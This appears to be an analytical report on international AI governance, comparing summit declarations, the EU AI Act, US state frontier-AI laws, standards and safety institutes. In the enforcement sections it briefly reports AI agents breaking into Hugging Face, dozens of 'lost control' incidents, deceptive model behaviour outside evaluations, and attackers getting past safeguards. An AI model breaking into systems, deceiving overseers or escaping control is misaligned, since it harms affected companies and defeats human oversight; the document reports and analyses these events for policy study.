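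In English, "safety" usually refers to accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" to attacks and threats to the state. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers saw a change of priorities. Both words can be translated into Chinese as *ānquán*, so a Chinese translation may not show the change.

The difference affects what a safety test covers. A British evaluator might test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. A Chinese company's *ānquán* test also checks for politically forbidden content. If the two governments agreed to recognise each other's "safety assessments", each might accept tests it had not intended to.

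In nuclear policy, Chinese translators use *ānquán* for safety and *ānbǎo* (安保) for security, because international agencies treat preventing reactor accidents and preventing uranium theft as separate jobs. AI negotiators could adopt the same convention.

"Control" is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. In the Call for Control, leaders want AI to remain under human control, but the title could equally refer to governments controlling companies. American officials also use the word for restrictions on chip exports. The Chinese word *kěkòng* (可控), "controllable", can describe a model that obeys its operator, but in Chinese technology policy the phrase *ānquán kěkòng*, "secure and controllable", has also long referred to equipment that foreign suppliers can't interfere with or cut off. A Chinese official who endorses controllable AI may be thinking of dependence on American chips as much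 as of a model that escapes its developer.

Some meanings are still shared. China's guidance now covers loss of control in the sense that the Paris signatories used, and people can agree, without defining any terms, that an AI agent shouldn't break into a hospital. Misunderstandings are more likely over general words than over descriptions of specific events. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend shared, machine-readable vocabularies that give each term a fixed definition and show how it relates to other terms. Drafters could link the Chinese and English words to the same entry if they first agreed on its definition.

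### Is fragmentation a problem?

The number of overlapping texts is a common complaint. A UN advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles in 2024, but found no global framework to coordinate them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that, despite the many frameworks, only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. The signatory table supports this, since Canada is the only country that signed all seven texts listed from Bletchley to the Paris Call. Scholars had also made 47 proposals for new international AI institutions by 2023.

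Golpayegani and colleagues argue that limited coordination leaves institutions working in isolation on risks that cross borders. Overlap between the declarations also lets governments choose which one to cite. A state that doesn't want to press its companies to accept outside evaluation can point to its New Delhi signature and correctly claim that it supports international cooperation on AI.

Overlapping texts are one of the main ways agreement spreads. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, notes that the G20 copied the OECD's five principles, which took them to countries that had never adopted the original. The G7 reused the OECD's phrase about datasets, processes and decisions. The Paris signatories built on the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments.

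New texts also bring in new countries. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, ten had not signed at Bletchley in their own right, including Norway, Kazakhstan and South Africa, though four of the ten belong to the EU, which had signed. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call after missing Bletchley, Seoul and the 2025 Paris summit. A single negotiation in 2023 would have left these governments out or forced them to accept a text that others had written.

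Declarations that copy earlier ones also copy their omissions. Cupać found that the OECD principles mention gender once, and the G20 principles repeat that one mention. UNESCO wrote its own text, which devotes a whole policy area to gender.

Fragmentation does less harm to principles than to the practical arrangements that depend on them. A company can endorse five slightly different definitions of transparency at almost no cost, but if five governments require incompatible tests of the same model, it has to pay for all five, and regulators still can't compare the results. All twelve texts mention shared standards, but only the Paris signatories promised to create them.

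## Have the declarations changed laws, standards and institutions?

Declarations are not legally binding, but legislators can copy their wording into law and finance ministries can fund the bodies proposed in them. This influence is hard to prove because governments wrote AI laws in the same years they signed declarations, and they may have done both for the same reason, such as the sudden popularity of ChatGPT.

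Copied wording is the easiest evidence to find, but it shows only that drafters had read a declaration, not that they would have acted differently without it. Legislators may also name a declaration as the reason for a law, though governments like to mention texts they have signed. A new body with its own budget is better evidence because it costs money. The best evidence would be a change that would not have happened without the declaration. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2023 Bletchley summit, but researchers can often check whether the work had begun before it.

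### A borrowed definition

The definition of an AI system is the clearest case of copied wording. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The final Act instead covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The OECD had adopted those words in November 2023, while EU negotiators were still working on the Act, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty also uses them.

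The wording of the definition affects who has to comply. The definition covers a bank's model that learned from past loans, but not software that applies a fixed rule written by the bank's staff, such as refusing every applicant with debts above a certain level.

The OECD deserves less credit for the Act itself, because the Commission had proposed a law two and a half years earlier and would have needed a definition with or without the OECD's. Shared principles have also not produced identical laws. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) compares how national rules put the OECD's principle on robustness into practice and finds a "patchwork", with differences even between countries that imposed the same type of requirement.

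### What the new laws require

The newer laws on powerful models are more specific than the declarations about who must report what, and when.

| Law | Status | Disclosure | Incident reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation for regulators, public summary of training content | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Optional under the Act; expected under the code, with exceptions |
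| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, and a report for each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Same framework and report as in California, plus a statement filed with the state | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose its extent |
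| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Published safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Mandatory independent audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Notice to users, labels on AI-generated content | Developers of the largest systems must monitor incidents and submit their safety measures to the ministry | The ministry can investigate |

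### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Act requires every company that provides one to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

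These duties are broad, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that legislators left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that follow the code must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Industry objected that the evaluator requirement went beyond the Act, but Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

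Legislators told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to take account of international approaches when it helped draw up the code. The code also asks for a safety framework with risk thresholds, as companies had promised in Seoul. But a resemblance doesn't show which text influenced which. CSIS argues that the American, European and company rules developed together, because the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on all of them. It regards President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued two days before the Bletchley Declaration, as the first internationally influential document on frontier AI.

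The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than thirty providers received a request, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

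After the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

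That would require more people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. 高 also reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline had been the previous August.

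The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, but the rules for high-risk systems were delayed, as were the logging duties. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when technical standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules may start before the standards exist.

### California and the states that followed

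California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, although, according to National Law Review, some provisions start a year later. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

When State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, added these duties in July 2025, he credited a working group convened by the governor (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). He didn't credit a summit, but the duties clearly resemble the promise companies made in Seoul 14 months earlier to publish frameworks of this kind. The consequences are different in California, where a company that ignores its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which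 the state's attorney general can seek in court, according to O'Melveny.

The penalty applies to rules that the company largely writes for itself. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

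It is much easier to prove that New York copied California than that either state copied a summit declaration. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's governor had agreed with legislators to bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules. Penalties start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

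Legislators in New York and California left out the firmest promise companies made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but CSIS reports that the final text doesn't include this ban. California considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. Both states require companies to explain how they deal with dangerous models, but neither directly forbids them to release one.

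Illinois went further than the two earlier laws by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as the main difference. Developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns and give those who use it monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

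### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a much bigger test of SB 53. At a hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents, such as death, physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour outside an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

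The office replied that the legislature had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but people wanted a frontier AI law for events like AI agents breaking into another company. Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered such a break-in. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but it would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. In August's investigation, by contrast, METR and Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

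New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline may not solve the problem, because its definition of a critical safety incident also depends on injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that happens outside a test meant to provoke it. New York's law might therefore not require anyone to report a similar break-in either.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under much older kinds of law, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He wants court orders, the return of profits and $2,500 for each violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled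 out one company for a problem every major developer has identified.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. No court has ruled on this. If a court agrees with him, a company's signature on a declaration might become evidence against it, because customers could have relied on what the company promised. This would give voluntary promises some legal force, but it might encourage companies to make vaguer ones.

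### South Korea and the Council of Europe treaty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country hosted the Seoul summit. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. For "high-impact" uses, which include loan decisions, companies must also plan how to explain results and provide human oversight.

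The penalties are small, at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so companies currently risk little by ignoring the law. Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years before the summit and would probably have passed one anyway. The summit is more directly linked to South Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 and now has a legal basis in the Act.

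Japan signed the same Seoul texts and led the Hiroshima Process, but its 2025 AI law has no penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues say the law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Two governments can evidently draw different legal conclusions from the same declarations.

The Council of Europe's convention would bind states more firmly. A state that ratifies it must ensure transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It must also have a process for assessing risks, and report regularly to the other parties. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and had none by March 2026.

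The convention also lets governments choose how to deal with private companies, as long as they address the risks, and doesn't require them to apply it to national security. But a government that has ratified a treaty can't abandon it as easily as a summit text. The convention takes its definition of AI from the OECD, and its negotiators turned several principles from declarations into duties.

### How a principle becomes a test

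An auditor can't check whether a system is "transparent" without knowing what to look for. In the case of the bank's loan model, getting from the principle to a test takes several steps (the figures in the third are invented):

1. Under the OECD principles, people should get meaningful information about what an AI system can and can't do.
2. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy in the instructions for use.
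3. A technical standard could then require an error rate for men and another for women, measured on at least 5,000 past applications that the model had not seen in training.
4. An auditor repeats the measurement and compares the result with the instructions.

Most of the disagreement comes at the third step. Engineers have to decide which errors count, how many applications are enough and how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. These choices are partly political, and a declaration can leave them all for later.

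The best-known international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and applies to organisations rather than models. It includes who is responsible for an AI system, how the organisation assesses the system's effects and how it deals with suppliers. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has these processes. A certified bank could still have a model that treats women unfairly, although the processes should make it more likely that somebody notices.

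The declarations probably did little to bring about ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO and its partner the IEC had set up their AI committee in 2017, two years before the OECD principles. California's SB 53 has since given the standard more weight by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as examples of such standards.

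European standards bodies had to write new standards for the AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 was not a ready substitute. It lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. The bodies' delays helped postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Governments have been asking for common AI standards since 2019, but writing them takes years of specialists' time, and few declarations include an offer to fund that work.

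### The institutes that began at Bletchley

The strongest evidence of the summits' influence is the group of public institutes that test advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. These institutes have staff, budgets and computers. Even here, the summit wasn't the only cause, since Britain's institute grew out of a task force the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million.

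The International Network of AI Safety Institutes depended more on the summits than the institutes themselves did. It held its first meeting in San Francisco six months after the Seoul summit. Without that summit, ten governments with such different AI policies probably would not have formed the network that year.

The British and American institutes and the international network later dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute now has "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some of the American institute's work continued under the new name. CSIS reports that CAISI signed agreements in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its existing agreements with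 Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration had rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy but kept the people who could test models, probably because it needed their skills.

The network has also tested models jointly. Its first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 to compare methods. The second tested the safety of two open models in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and people still needed to check the AI system that graded the answers. A third exercise examined AI agents and focused on how choices such as the number of attempts affect a score.

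These exercises used models that people could already download, so they were better suited to developing common methods than to finding dangers before release. Developers can also refuse to take part, because their agreements with CAISI are voluntary.

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where governments agreed to support a review of the evidence led by Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. ITU says the 2025 edition involved experts from 33 countries and describes it as a scientific foundation for standards. This describes the report's purpose but doesn't show that any particular standard depended on it. According to CSIS, the 2026 edition warned that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards and that it remains uncertain how well many protections work in practice.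 This should worry legislators who are making companies' existing safeguards mandatory.

No comparable report existed before the Bletchley summit, so this one probably exists because of it. If the UN's scientific panel lasts, the report may have been most valuable as a trial run for that panel.

### Does soft law delay binding rules?

Soft law is quick to agree, and it lets states learn more about a problem before they fix the rules, as Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). But Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack argued in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that states can also use soft law to weaken a binding rule they dislike.

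In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House then considered government review of models before release, and one of President Trump's advisers spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme instead. This can be read as a soft arrangement replacing a stricter one that officials had discussed. But the administration generally opposed regulation, and it might have done nothing without a voluntary option.

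The Mythos case is also ambiguous evidence about whether voluntary commitments work. CSIS considers Anthropic's decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have forced it and that another company might have decided differently. Since then, leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause without needing anyone's permission. The objection that soft law is easy to sign and easy to drop is correct.

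The claim that the declarations delay legislation is weaker. Within three years of Bletchley, the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois had all adopted laws covering advanced models, and several of these governments had also signed summit texts. There is little sign that the declarations delayed any of these laws, though some might have come sooner without them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are late because of standards and pressure to simplify regulation, not because governments thought the New Delhi Declaration was enough.

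A better criticism is that legislators mostly made compulsory what companies had already agreed to do, such as publishing a framework, and often dropped what companies opposed. CSIS suggests that once California had settled on its milder version, the other states' bills quickly moved toward it. Voluntary commitments may have made these laws easier to pass but also lowered expectations of what a law should require. A legislature can require more, as Illinois did with audits, though it took the states three attempts to get them.

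Supporters can fairly argue that a modest law is better than none. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The OECD's definition also spared several groups of negotiators from having to argue over one, and the institutes gave governments people who could tell them whether a company's claims were plausible. A legislature without a definition or that expertise has more to do before it can write a good law.

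Laws can also influence declarations. California's whistleblower protections were already law when governments promised confidential channels in the Paris Call. The Call could now spread the idea to signatories with weak protections.

In September 2026, state legislators who had sponsored binding AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois also called for a voluntary agreement. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the leading developers to agree among themselves on how fast to develop AI, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They didn't want the agreement to replace legislation, and they asked that independent third parties be able to verify it.
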